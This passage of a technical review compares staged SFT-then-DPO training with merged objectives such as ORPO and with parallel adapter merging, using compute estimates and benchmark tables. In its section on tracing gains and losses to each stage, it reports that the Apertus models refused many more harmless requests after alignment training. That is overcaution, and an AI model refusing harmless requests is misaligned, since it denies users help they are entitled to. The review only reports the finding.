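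In early experiments, they also found that results got worse when both stages used the same prompts, so they used different prompts for each stage. They give no figures for this. If it holds more widely, developers could run a better pipeline than SFT and DPO on the same pairs, which is the baseline for ORPO's 45% saving. ORPO always draws both of its training signals from the same prompts, and no one has shown whether this makes its results worse too.

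### Tuning and repeated runs

A pipeline has more settings to tune than a merged objective. SFT and DPO each need a learning rate and a number of epochs, and DPO also needs $\beta$. ORPO needs one learning rate, one number of epochs and $\lambda$. The stages of a pipeline can also interact, so tuning each one separately can miss good combinations of settings. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that lowering the SFT learning rate raised the win rate after DPO by 6 points.

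In their hyperparameter search, Mahadik and colleagues tried 9 to 18 combinations of $\beta$ and DPO learning rate for each model. For Qwen3-8B, 15 combinations took 1,578 H100 GPU-hours. Across all models and datasets, 142 runs took 8,454 GPU-hours, and the evaluations took another 3,395.

Skipping the search is risky. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart on the Elo scale, so the best version would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on SFT by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. Good settings also did not transfer reliably between models or datasets. Of nine combinations tried on every model, the best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion one. For the two largest models, the best combination on one preference dataset was the worst on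 another. These results come from one training run per combination, and they don't show whether ORPO's $\lambda$ transfers any better.

Short runs reduce the compute needed to find good settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. Running all 15 combinations for 30% of training and finishing only the best three would take about 700 GPU-hours instead of 1,578. The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the best settings, so each candidate still needs a proper evaluation. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* reports 36 to 44 hours to evaluate one model on all four of its tasks, about as long as SFT and DPO together, and merging doesn't reduce the evaluation time per candidate.

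Over 15 runs on the same pairs, DPO uses $240PL$ of compute per pair and ORPO uses $180PL$. But all 15 DPO runs start from the same SFT model, so they can share one set of cached reference probabilities, which reduces DPO's total to $184PL$. DPO's only other extra compute is the SFT stage, which the developer runs once, not for every DPO setting.

Sharing the SFT stage is a clear advantage when there are many demonstrations. With the data that Mahadik and colleagues used, one SFT run and 15 DPO runs take about 85 million times $PL$ operations. A merged method such as ALRIGHT would take about 412 million times $PL$, because it would have to process the demonstrations again for every setting. Trying five SFT learning rates, as Mahadik and colleagues did in a separate test, would raise the pipeline's total only to 179 million times $PL$.

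The same applies when a dataset changes. To test UltraFeedback, Mahadik and colleagues kept their SFT models and repeated only DPO. Repeating SFT as well would have taken about 25 times as many operations per run, if the answers were equally long. A merged run on both datasets produces no separate SFT checkpoint, so a full retraining has to include the demonstrations even when only the preferences have changed. The pipeline loses this advantage when the demonstrations change, because a new SFT model requires new reference probabilities and another round of DPO.

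## Keeping the objectives separate: sequential stages and parallel training

Keeping a separate SFT checkpoint can save compute. It also lets a developer sample preference pairs from the checkpoint, test it before going further and choose new settings for the next stage. A merged run from a raw model loses much of this.

### Training on the model's own answers

After SFT, the model can write several answers to a prompt, and a judge can pick the best and the worst as a preference pair. These pairs are on-policy, so they contain mistakes the model itself makes. Suppose a model gives a good answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, and DPO raises the chosen answer's raw score by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 1. The good answer's probability rises to 76% if the rejected answer is the model's usual mistake, but to just 54% if it is a mistake that only other models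 make.

A raw model can't supply useful pairs of this kind when a merged run begins. Raghavendra and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B often answered school maths problems with a single word or phrase, even when instructed in the system message to work step by step. Pairs sampled from such a model would mostly compare one poor answer with another.

Recent evidence for on-policy pairs comes from Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, developed mainly by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe two kinds of DPO run from the same SFT checkpoint of the smaller model. Offline DPO used fixed pairs, which they had built from the answers of 24 models. Online DPO sampled eight new answers to each prompt from the model in training, and a judge model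 scored them to find the best and the worst. The table gives scores on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a multi-turn test of the same skill:

| Apertus 1.5 8B | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

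Online DPO gained 5.9 points on IFEval, while offline DPO gained nothing. The source of the answers may not explain the whole difference. In the 70-billion-parameter model's recipe, the offline and online stages also used different judges, learning rates and versions of the DPO loss, and the 8-billion-parameter runs may have differed in the same ways.

On-policy pairs didn't always work on their own, either. Online DPO alone made the larger model's answers short and brittle, so Xu and colleagues added an offline DPO stage before it. Reinforcement learning had already cut that model's average chat answer from 367 to 253 tokens. If a model writes only short answers, the judge has no long ones to prefer, which may be why answers from other models helped.

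Many staged pipelines don't use this advantage, because their preference pairs come from other models, as Zephyr's did. A merged run could also start sampling answers from the model being trained once those answers are usable, but it would then resemble a two-stage pipeline with a gradual boundary.

### How much SFT preference training needs

Tunstall and colleagues' poor result with DPO on the raw Mistral 7B suggested that DPO needs SFT first. Raghavendra and colleagues tested how much SFT it needs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, using 1,000, 100 or none for SFT and the rest for DPO. Without SFT, accuracy on GSM8K hardly improved. Using up to a tenth of the examples for SFT raised results on such tests by 15 to 20%. For instruction-following, the benefit of SFT was more gradual. KTO showed the same pattern as DPO.

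They then checked 50 GSM8K answers from each model by hand. The model trained with DPO alone wrote out some reasoning, but not in the format specified in the prompt. The model with 1,000 SFT examples used the format and solved many more problems. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that step-by-step answers differ so much from the raw model's usual output that DPO's implicit penalty limits how far the model can move towards them. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, did improve maths slightly. The preference pairs may add to the problem, because the DPO loss depends only on how the two answers in a pair differ. If both use the right format, the model learns little about it.

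This is good evidence against training on preferences alone, but not much evidence for or against merging. Raghavendra and colleagues did not test a merged objective. ORPO and DPO with an NLL term train the model to imitate the chosen answer from the first step, so they can teach the format too. The result also shows that a separate SFT stage can be small, at least for a narrow task. In maths, the best division of the budget was only modestly better than spending all of it on SFT.

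### What the demonstrations decide

SFT can determine a model's stance on political topics as well as the format of its answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, and the shift was nearly complete after 9% of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15 and left that of a neutral stance almost unchanged. The models learned the stances most common in their data. Among the training examples related to the test topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

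Bhatia and colleagues call the later effect of preference optimisation minimal, which understates it for two of the three methods they tried. On UltraFeedback, the largest shift was 0.13 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The SimPO shift, for support on climate change, is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

The choice of method mattered more when the two answers in each pair expressed opposing values. For 9,453 prompts, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write one answer in favour of a position and one against it. When the supportive answers were chosen, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When the opposing answers were chosen, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because the SFT model it started from rarely took that side.

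A developer with separate stages can measure these stances after SFT and change the demonstrations or the preference data before continuing. ORPO doesn't allow this because it produces no intermediate SFT model to check. But when both datasets express similar values, as standard ones seem to, the order of training should matter less, and this argument for separate stages weakens.

### Two pipelines from 2026

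Developers still train in stages. The smaller Apertus model went through SFT, long-context SFT, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, online DPO and self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In SDPO, a judge comments on how well an answer follows the project's published principles, and the model learns to answer as it would if those comments were in the prompt. The larger model went through SFT, long-context SFT, reinforcement learning, offline DPO and online DPO.

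EngGPT2 is an Italian and English model from the Italian company Engineering Group. It has 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. After pretraining, it went through long-context adaptation, mid-training on reasoning data, SFT, anchored preference optimisation (APO, a variant of DPO) and a final merge of model weights (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, *EngGPT2*, 2026). The preference pairs are off-policy because they come from two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

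| | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EngGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Preference learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ offline, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ online | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Main SFT data | 159 billion tokens | 155 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Preference data | 242,688 prompts | 245,898 pairs, then 242,688 prompts | 1 billion tokens |
| Longest text in main SFT stage | 16,384 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
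| Longest text in preference stage | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,000 tokens |

(Ciarfaglia and colleagues give 2.5 billion tokens as the size of the SFT data, but the datasets in their table add up to only 456 million.)

The SFT learning rate is between 4 and 12 times the preference rate, a smaller gap than Zephyr's factor of 40. The amounts of data differ far more. With one pair per prompt and at most 4,096 tokens for each prompt and answer, the smaller Apertus model's DPO stage trained on no more than 2 billion tokens, about an eightieth of the SFT total. Ciarfaglia and colleagues halved the maximum text length for APO because preference pairs need about twice as much memory in the forward pass.

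These differences make a single summed loss awkward. They matter less when the two losses alternate, because each kind of batch could have its own learning rate, size and text length. Both teams trained in stages, but that doesn't mean they tried merging and rejected it.

Raghavendra and colleagues' warning about reusing prompts may apply to Ciarfaglia and colleagues, who deliberately took all their APO prompts from the SFT data to keep the two stages consistent. Their model still improved during the preference stage, but without a run on new prompts, we can't tell whether the reuse limited that improvement.

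Staged training did cause forgetting in Apertus. Ordinary SFT cut the smaller model's score on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, from 54.8 to 8.3 at the longest length. Xu and colleagues kept the stages separate and responded with the long-context SFT stage, which mixed long documents with data replayed from the earlier SFT stage.

### Tracing gains and losses to a stage

Xu and colleagues tested their models after each stage. In the table, "SFT" includes the long-context stage and "DPO" includes both kinds of DPO for the larger model. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

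| | 8B: SFT | + RL | + DPO | + SDPO | 70B: SFT | + RL | + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |

The average score across all 37 benchmarks rose at every stage, so later training did not cause a general loss of ability. But the larger model lost 8.5 points on BBH during DPO while gaining 33.5 on AlpacaEval. Both models also refused many more harmless requests after the alignment stages. A developer who sees such a loss can return to the previous checkpoint and train the next stage differently. A merged run would produce the same low BBH score, and the developer could not tell from it which part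 of training caused the loss.

Repeating a merged run with several values of $w$ or $\lambda$, as Fernando and colleagues and Hong and colleagues did, can still show what improves and what declines, but each value takes another full run. Results measured after each stage also depend on the order of the stages, so DPO might have had a different effect on BBH if it had come before reinforcement learning.

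The larger Apertus model shows both the benefit and the risk of having many stages. SDPO seemed to make the model worse at maths, so Xu and colleagues released the DPO checkpoint instead. After the release, they found that the DPO and SDPO runs had used inconsistent tokenizer settings. With consistent settings, SDPO training was stable and improved the model's agreement with the published principles by 2.4%. Keeping separate checkpoints prevented the error from spoiling the whole model, but the error could arise because the model was passed from one run to another.

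### PAFT: separate adapters from one base

Parallel training is meant to prevent forgetting without a merged loss. In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) train an SFT adapter on UltraChat and a DPO adapter on UltraFeedback in separate LoRA runs from the same raw model, then combine the two sets of weight changes. Neither run can overwrite the other, so the forgetting theorem, which covers sequential runs, doesn't apply.

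The conflict can return when the adapters are combined, because they may change the same weight in opposite directions. Pentyala and colleagues try to reduce this interference by making the SFT adapter sparse, so that it changes fewer weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \gamma\,\lVert \delta_{\text{SFT}} \rVert_1.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$ is the change that SFT makes to the weights. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of the changes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the SFT loss for a single weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta-a)^2$, the best change without a penalty is $a$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a change of $a = 0.6$ shrinks to 0.5, and any change smaller than 0.1 becomes exactly zero. The penalty therefore removes small changes and keeps most of each large one.

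Pentyala and colleagues used $\gamma$ values of 0.0001 and 0.001. The penalty made the SFT adapter more than 90% sparse, counting weight changes below 10⁻⁵ as close to zero. The DPO adapter was already sparse without a penalty, which they can't explain. The learning rates may be part of the reason. They used Zephyr's settings, and a much lower rate for DPO would leave more of its weight changes below a fixed threshold.

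### Task arithmetic and TIES on four weights

Task arithmetic adds the changes from both adapters to the original weights, sometimes after multiplying each set by a constant. TIES tries to limit interference in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each adapter and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, choose the sign with the larger total change behind it.
3. Average the remaining changes that have this sign and discard the others.

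The example below uses four weights and keeps the two largest changes from each adapter:

| Change to weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT adapter | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| DPO adapter | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SFT adapter after step 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DPO adapter after step 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

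For weights 1 and 4, TIES prevents a small change from one adapter from reducing a large opposing change from the other. For weight 3, both adapters make large, opposing changes. Task arithmetic gives a compromise of 0.2, while TIES keeps the full SFT change and drops the DPO change. Dropping the DPO change helps only if it was unimportant, and its size doesn't prove that it was.

(The rule printed in *PAFT* counts signs and ignores size. With only two adapters, it produces a tie whenever they disagree, so the example uses the usual rule.)

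### Results on Mistral and Llama

Pentyala and colleagues compared five ways of combining the adapters. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tried linear merging, which averages the weights, and SLERP, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. DARE TIES drops a random share of the changes and scales up the rest before applying TIES. The table gives the average of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, in per cent:

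| | Mistral 7B, sparse SFT | Mistral 7B, plain SFT | Llama-3-8B, sparse SFT | Llama-3-8B, plain SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.6 | 60.7 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.9 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Parallel, linear | 64.1 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Parallel, SLERP | 64.2 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| Parallel, task arithmetic | 64.9 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| Parallel, TIES | 65.2 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
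| Parallel, DARE TIES | 64.8 | 57.3 | 65.7 | 60.9 |

The main result for Mistral is 65.2% with TIES, against 63.5% for the ordinary sequential pipeline. TIES is the best of five merging methods, selected on the same tests that measure its lead. The five sparse merges average 64.7%, which reduces the lead to 1.2 points. Against the sequential pipeline with a sparse first stage, the lead is 0.8 points.

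Pentyala and colleagues believe that the sequential model forgot much of what it had learned from SFT. But Mistral had learned very little from SFT on these tests, since the raw model already averaged 60.9%. On GSM8K, for example, SFT alone lowered the score from 37.0% to 35.3%, while DPO alone raised it to 43.4%. The TIES merge scored 42.8%, which was better than the sequential model's 38.4% but no better than DPO alone.

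The TruthfulQA results are stronger evidence for combining SFT and DPO. Each method alone scored about 45%, while the sequential model scored 50.8% and the TIES merge scored 54.5%. However, the released version of Zephyr, which was also trained sequentially, scored 57.4%, so a well-trained sequential pipeline can match the merge on this test.

On Llama-3-8B, task arithmetic had a much larger lead over the sequential pipeline, 7.5 points, but the sequential model scored below both SFT alone and the raw model, which averaged 62.2%. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When Pentyala and colleagues replaced DPO with ORPO as the second stage, the average was again 58.8%, and most of the individual scores were nearly the same. Two different losses are unlikely to lower the scores this similarly by chance. A fault that both runs shared, for example in how they loaded the SFT adapter,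 seems more likely. The best parallel model scored 3.8 points higher than SFT alone.

The sparsity penalty helps fewer merging methods than Pentyala and colleagues claim. They say it improved all of them, but linear merging was slightly better without it on both models. With ORPO in place of DPO, three of the five methods did better without the penalty. It helped a lot only with TIES and DARE TIES, which performed badly with a plain SFT adapter and, on Mistral, scored below the raw model. Without the penalty, task arithmetic, a simpler method, came within 0.5 points of the best Mistral result.

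None of this shows that the merged Mistral and Llama models are good assistants, because five of the six leaderboard tests are multiple choice and the other is GSM8K. Pentyala and colleagues report chat results for two other models, with length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 30.6% at 7 billion parameters and 38.6% at 70 billion. Those models also ranked first in their classes on the Open LLM Leaderboard. However, judging by the names of the starting models, other developers had already merged or fine-tuned them, and the comparison tables omit the starting models' scores.

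Parallel training keeps some advantages of separate stages. Each adapter can have its own data and learning rate, and a developer can try new merging weights without retraining. But the DPO run starts from the raw model, so pairs sampled from the SFT model would be off-policy for it. Later updates are also awkward. Pentyala and colleagues warn that more SFT on the merged model may cause forgetting, while training another adapter means another merge.

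EngGPT2's developers combined weights after sequential training instead. They saved 16 checkpoints during the preference run and averaged various selections of two to six of them with the SFT model. If $\theta_i$ are the selected checkpoints and $w_i$ their weights in the average, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{SFT}}).$$

With three checkpoints at a weight of 0.1 each, the final model keeps 30% of their average change from the SFT model. The candidate merges performed about equally well, and the developers chose one that gave the SFT model most of the weight. From SFT to the final model, MMLU-Pro rose from 50.7% to 57.3%, and AIME 2026 rose from 53% to 70% (16 to 21 of 30 problems). Ciarfaglia and colleagues credit these gains to APO, but they list identical scores for the APO stage and the final merged model, so the effect of the merge itself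 is unknown. Still, a small part of the preference stage's weight change was evidently enough for a clear improvement.

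## Independent comparisons on generation, reasoning and factual tasks

Most results so far come from the people who invented the method being tested. They choose the baselines and usually know their own method's settings better than a rival's. Researchers who use both ORPO and DPO only as baselines have little reason to favour either, but they may not tune either one carefully.

### What a fair test needs

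A fair test starts every method from the same base model and gives each one the same data, which is difficult with merged methods. If ORPO trains a base model on 60,000 preference pairs while the two-stage pipeline also gets 200,000 demonstrations, the extra data gives the pipeline an advantage unrelated to the order of training. If ORPO starts from the SFT model instead, the data match, but both runs have a separate first stage, so the test compares two preference losses and no longer shows whether the stages should be merged.

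Each method also needs its own settings. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tests ORPO and three other losses with DPO's training settings, adjusting only the parameters specific to each loss. Some of these losses beat DPO. But Hong and colleagues used a much higher learning rate for ORPO than is usual for DPO, so settings that suit DPO could make ORPO perform worse. *From Baselines to Preferences* has a more informative design. It tests each method untuned, tuned and with rebalanced data, so readers can see which change produced a gain.

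In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) trained each model three times. For ORPO on Mistral 7B, the standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate was between 2.3 and 2.8 points, so a two-point lead in a single run could easily be due to chance.

The ranking of two methods can depend on whether the evaluation corrects for response length. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compares DPO with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which has a built-in imitation term. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 39.9% for CPO and 31.4% for DPO. With the length correction, the rates were 34.9% for CPO and 35.1% for DPO.

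No study below clearly meets all of these conditions.

### Open-ended generation

The most careful early comparison comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, who tuned every baseline and tested it in four settings. In two of them, they ran SFT on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. In the other two, they started from released chat models, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and paired the answers that a ranking model scored highest and lowest. ORPO started from the same SFT or chat model as DPO, so this is a comparison of losses. The table gives win rates in per cent:

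| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | | | Arena-Hard | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Start | ORPO | DPO | Start | ORPO | DPO |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 22.3 | 25.8 | 32.6 |

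DPO beats ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. Its 0.4-point lead on the SFT version of Mistral is well within the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a 15% win rate on 805 prompts, but its leads of 6 and 12 points on the Llama models exceed the sampling error. ORPO's only win is on Arena-Hard, where scores were not corrected for length in this comparison.

The largest gap is on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the model itself wrote the chosen answers. ORPO therefore can't be falling behind only because it imitates weak answers from other models. Perhaps a model gains little from copying the best of its own five answers, and the SFT term dominates ORPO's updates.

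Most alternatives to a tuned DPO scored below it on AlpacaEval 2, whatever they added or removed. The imitation term may have lowered the scores of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, which all have one and trailed DPO in all four settings. But KTO and IPO, another variant of DPO, have no imitation term and also trailed DPO in all four. SimPO, which has neither an imitation term nor a reference model, beat DPO in every setting.

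These differences barely showed on MT-Bench, where ORPO and DPO scored within 0.1 of each other in every setting, even on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 as the judge. Meng and colleagues conclude that the test, with only 80 questions, separates methods poorly. The near-tie on MT-Bench between Zephyr and the better of Hong and colleagues' Mistral models is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good.

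*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* closely follows the same recipe two years later, with a small search over learning rates and $\beta$. DPO again beat CPO on the length-controlled measure in all four settings, but the scores changed a lot. On the SFT version of Llama-3-8B, DPO rose from 18.2% to 24.3% and CPO from 10.8% to 22.3%, which cut DPO's lead from 7.4 points to 2.0. Evidently, which team runs the experiment can affect the scores more than which loss it uses. The paper also tests two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, but only with losses that have no imitation term.

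### Whether ORPO needs a separate SFT stage

Hua and colleagues provide a more direct test of merging. As a baseline for IFT, they ran ORPO on UltraFeedback both from the raw Mistral 7B and after SFT on UltraChat. Together with their DPO runs, this gives all four combinations of start and loss:

| Mistral 7B | DPO, raw start | ORPO, raw start | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
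| AlpacaEval 1 (%) | 74.00 | 85.14 | 91.62 | 86.26 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 8.58 | 12.34 | 13.72 | 12.27 |
| GSM8K | 43.89 | 42.30 | 41.47 | 42.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.98 | 51.77 | 46.39 | 50.31 |
| ARC-Challenge, options scored | 61.86 | 56.66 | 63.91 | 58.45 |
| ARC-Challenge, answers written | 73.54 | 73.98 | 73.98 | 73.21 |

Running SFT before DPO raised win rates by 17.6 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. Running it before ORPO changed them by only +1.1 and −0.1 points, so ORPO's chat performance hardly depended on SFT. SFT followed by DPO still scored higher than ORPO applied directly to the base model, by 6.5 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 1.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but it had also trained on 200,000 more demonstrations.

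The rerun probably understates what ORPO can do. The single learning rate that Hua and colleagues used for every method was a sixteenth of the one that Hong and colleagues chose for ORPO. The released model Mistral-ORPO-α, also trained from the raw Mistral on UltraFeedback, has a plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.33%, compared with 8.82% for the rerun. (The IFT paper lists the 11.33% under length-controlled win rates, but Hong and colleagues reported it as a plain one.)

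Other evidence suggests that ORPO does benefit from SFT. In a footnote, Meng and colleagues state that ORPO worked better when started from their SFT checkpoints than from the base models. The footnote contains no figures, and the SFT checkpoints had also been trained on the UltraChat data. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that a two-stage version of ORPO beat the original on Llama 3.1 8B. The low learning rate in the IFT experiments may have hidden a benefit that appears when ORPO's hyperparameters are tuned.

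### The COALA study

Feng and Pilanci tested ORPO and DPO as baselines for their own method, COALA, which trains a small network on top of a frozen language model. They used four datasets and six models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, the newest being Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, both from 2024. They trained with and without prior SFT on the same dataset, and report that DPO often needed the prior SFT to beat a large SFT model, while ORPO depended on it least. This agrees with the chat results of Hua and colleagues. However, one of the six models, Dolphin, had already been instruction-tuned, so its runs "without SFT" did not start from a raw model.

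When both methods started from an SFT model, DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in all nine combinations of the three largest models and three datasets. Its lead ranged from 1.6 to 16.8 points. On UltraFeedback, the dataset most other studies use, the lead was 1.6 points on Mistral 7B, 3.5 on Dolphin and 6.0 on Llama-3.1-8B.

In the same study, 107 people also picked the best of four answers without knowing which method had produced each one. On tutoring questions, they chose DPO's answer 28.8% of the time and ORPO's 15.5%. On film reviews, the figures were 24.8% and 20.1%. Few studies in this literature use human judges, and here they favoured DPO over ORPO, as the automatic judge did. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlap on both tasks, though only slightly for tutoring.

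Several details make the automatic scores hard to trust:

- After training on UltraFeedback, the Mistral models scored 1.9 on MT-Bench with DPO and 1.2 with ORPO, below the 3.6 of the SFT model. Mistral models trained this way score about 7 elsewhere, so something probably went wrong in training or evaluation.
- On the same test and dataset, ORPO beat DPO on Llama-3.1-8B by 6.0 to 3.9, the reverse of the AlpacaEval ranking.
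- The paper describes averaging scores over twenty questions per judge, and some of the Arena-Hard win rates look like results from a sample of about that size. ORPO's 35.29%, for example, is 6 wins out of 17.
- SimPO won none of its Arena-Hard comparisons on two of the four datasets. Feng and Pilanci attribute this to its sensitivity to hyperparameters, which suggests that they had not found settings that worked.

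They also measured win rates with a different judge and reference model from the standard AlpacaEval 2, so the rates are not comparable with those of Meng and colleagues.

ORPO was the slowest method per epoch. For Llama-3.1-8B on the tutoring data, the paper lists 12,353 TFLOPs (trillions of operations) for ORPO, 10,253 for DPO and 2,851 for SFT. Counting operations by hand reverses the order of ORPO and DPO, with ORPO needing at least a fifth fewer. The published figures can't be complete counts, because 12,353 trillion operations would cover only about three tokens per answer across the 59,045 training pairs. If the figures are proportional to running time instead, ORPO alone would take 6% less time than SFT followed by DPO, a much smaller saving than advocates of merging usually assume.

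### Reasoning

On GSM8K, the four combinations that Hua and colleagues tested scored between 41.5% and 43.9%. Differences this small could be due to chance, so neither the loss nor the SFT stage had a clear effect.

ORPO did better in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which compares DPO variants on SFT versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B. ORPO had the highest average on both models and led on IFEval, BBH and MATH, although it had trailed DPO in chat on the same kinds of starting model. One explanation is that the imitation term preserves abilities that DPO weakens while it improves the style of the answers. Pang and colleagues' results with DPO and an NLL term also suggest that imitation helps more in mathematics than in chat. But every model in the survey had already been through SFT, so the result supports ORPO as a second stage, not as a replacement for both stages.

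The independent evidence on methods that mix imitation with reinforcement learning comes from Limozin and colleagues, who corrected the baseline and found that separate stages performed better in mathematics.

### Factual accuracy and safety

On TruthfulQA, Mistral trained with ORPO from the raw model scored 5.4 points higher than Mistral trained with SFT and then DPO. Replacing DPO with ORPO added 3.8 points without SFT and 3.9 points after it. Skipping SFT on UltraChat added 1.6 points for DPO and 1.5 for ORPO. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of loss, and a developer could get that part by running ORPO after SFT, without merging the stages.

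Even the choice of loss may matter mainly because it affects how much the model learns to copy UltraFeedback's answers. Copying them seems to raise the score on this test, where the plain SFT model from the same experiments beat all four, and ORPO encourages more copying than DPO. The released models differ in the same direction, with Mistral-ORPO-α scoring 60.59 and Zephyr 53.37, although they also differ in their data and number of epochs.

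ORPO has a clearer lead over DPO in updating single facts across languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* tests whether a model gives the new fact, still gives it when the question is reworded, leaves unrelated facts alone and can reason from the new one. ORPO beat DPO on all four measures, by between 3.3 and 6.1 points. Its average lead is 4.6 points. The paper's printed averages give a lead of only 3.2 because they list DPO at 83.26, when its four scores average 81.8.

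These scores cover short or prewritten answers, and written explanations can fail in other ways. In the survey by Feng and Pilanci, the ORPO model generated the explanation "Sonata is a Greek word meaning beautiful, light, and joyful", and the SFT model described a sonata as music composed by a child. These errors reflect the quality of that training more than ORPO in general, but a multiple-choice test could easily have missed both.

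Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that ORPO and DPO differ in how far they shift a model's behaviour. DPO restored safe behaviour best, but with some loss of general ability.

### Why the scoring method can change the ranking

When a multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of the listed options, the probability that the model gives to any other text has no effect.

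Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It begins its answer with "Canberra" 5% of the time, "Sydney" 4% of the time, and "The capital is" the remaining 91%. When it begins with "The capital is", the next word is "Sydney" 60% of the time. A test that compares the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the first word marks the model correct, because 5% is more than 4%. But when the model writes out an answer, that answer is Sydney about 59% of the time.

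DPO's loss, like the first kind of scoring, depends only on the gap in probability between complete answers. Widening that gap may raise multiple-choice scores even if the model's written answers do not improve. An imitation term widens the gap less, because it often makes similar wrong answers more likely too.

Hua and colleagues' results on two versions of ARC-Challenge fit this account. When answer options were scored, DPO beat ORPO by 5.2 points if training started from the raw model and by 5.5 if it followed SFT. When the models had to write their answers, DPO was 0.4 points behind from the raw model and 0.8 ahead after SFT. With the same change of format, Zephyr went from 10 points ahead of Mistral-ORPO-α to 1 point behind.

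The raw Mistral model scored 53.07 when it ranked the answer options and 73.04 when it wrote out its answers. DPO raised the ranking score by 9 to 11 points and the written score by less than 1. It apparently taught the model very little science, but changed how it ranks the options. A merged method that scores below DPO on the ranking test may therefore be just as good at answering the questions.

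*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites a study in which DPO similarly improved a model's accuracy at ranking answers but harmed its ability to generate them. TruthfulQA is an exception for ORPO, as it was for IFT, because DPO scored lower there from both starting points. The content of the training answers can affect results more than the scoring does.

### The studies side by side

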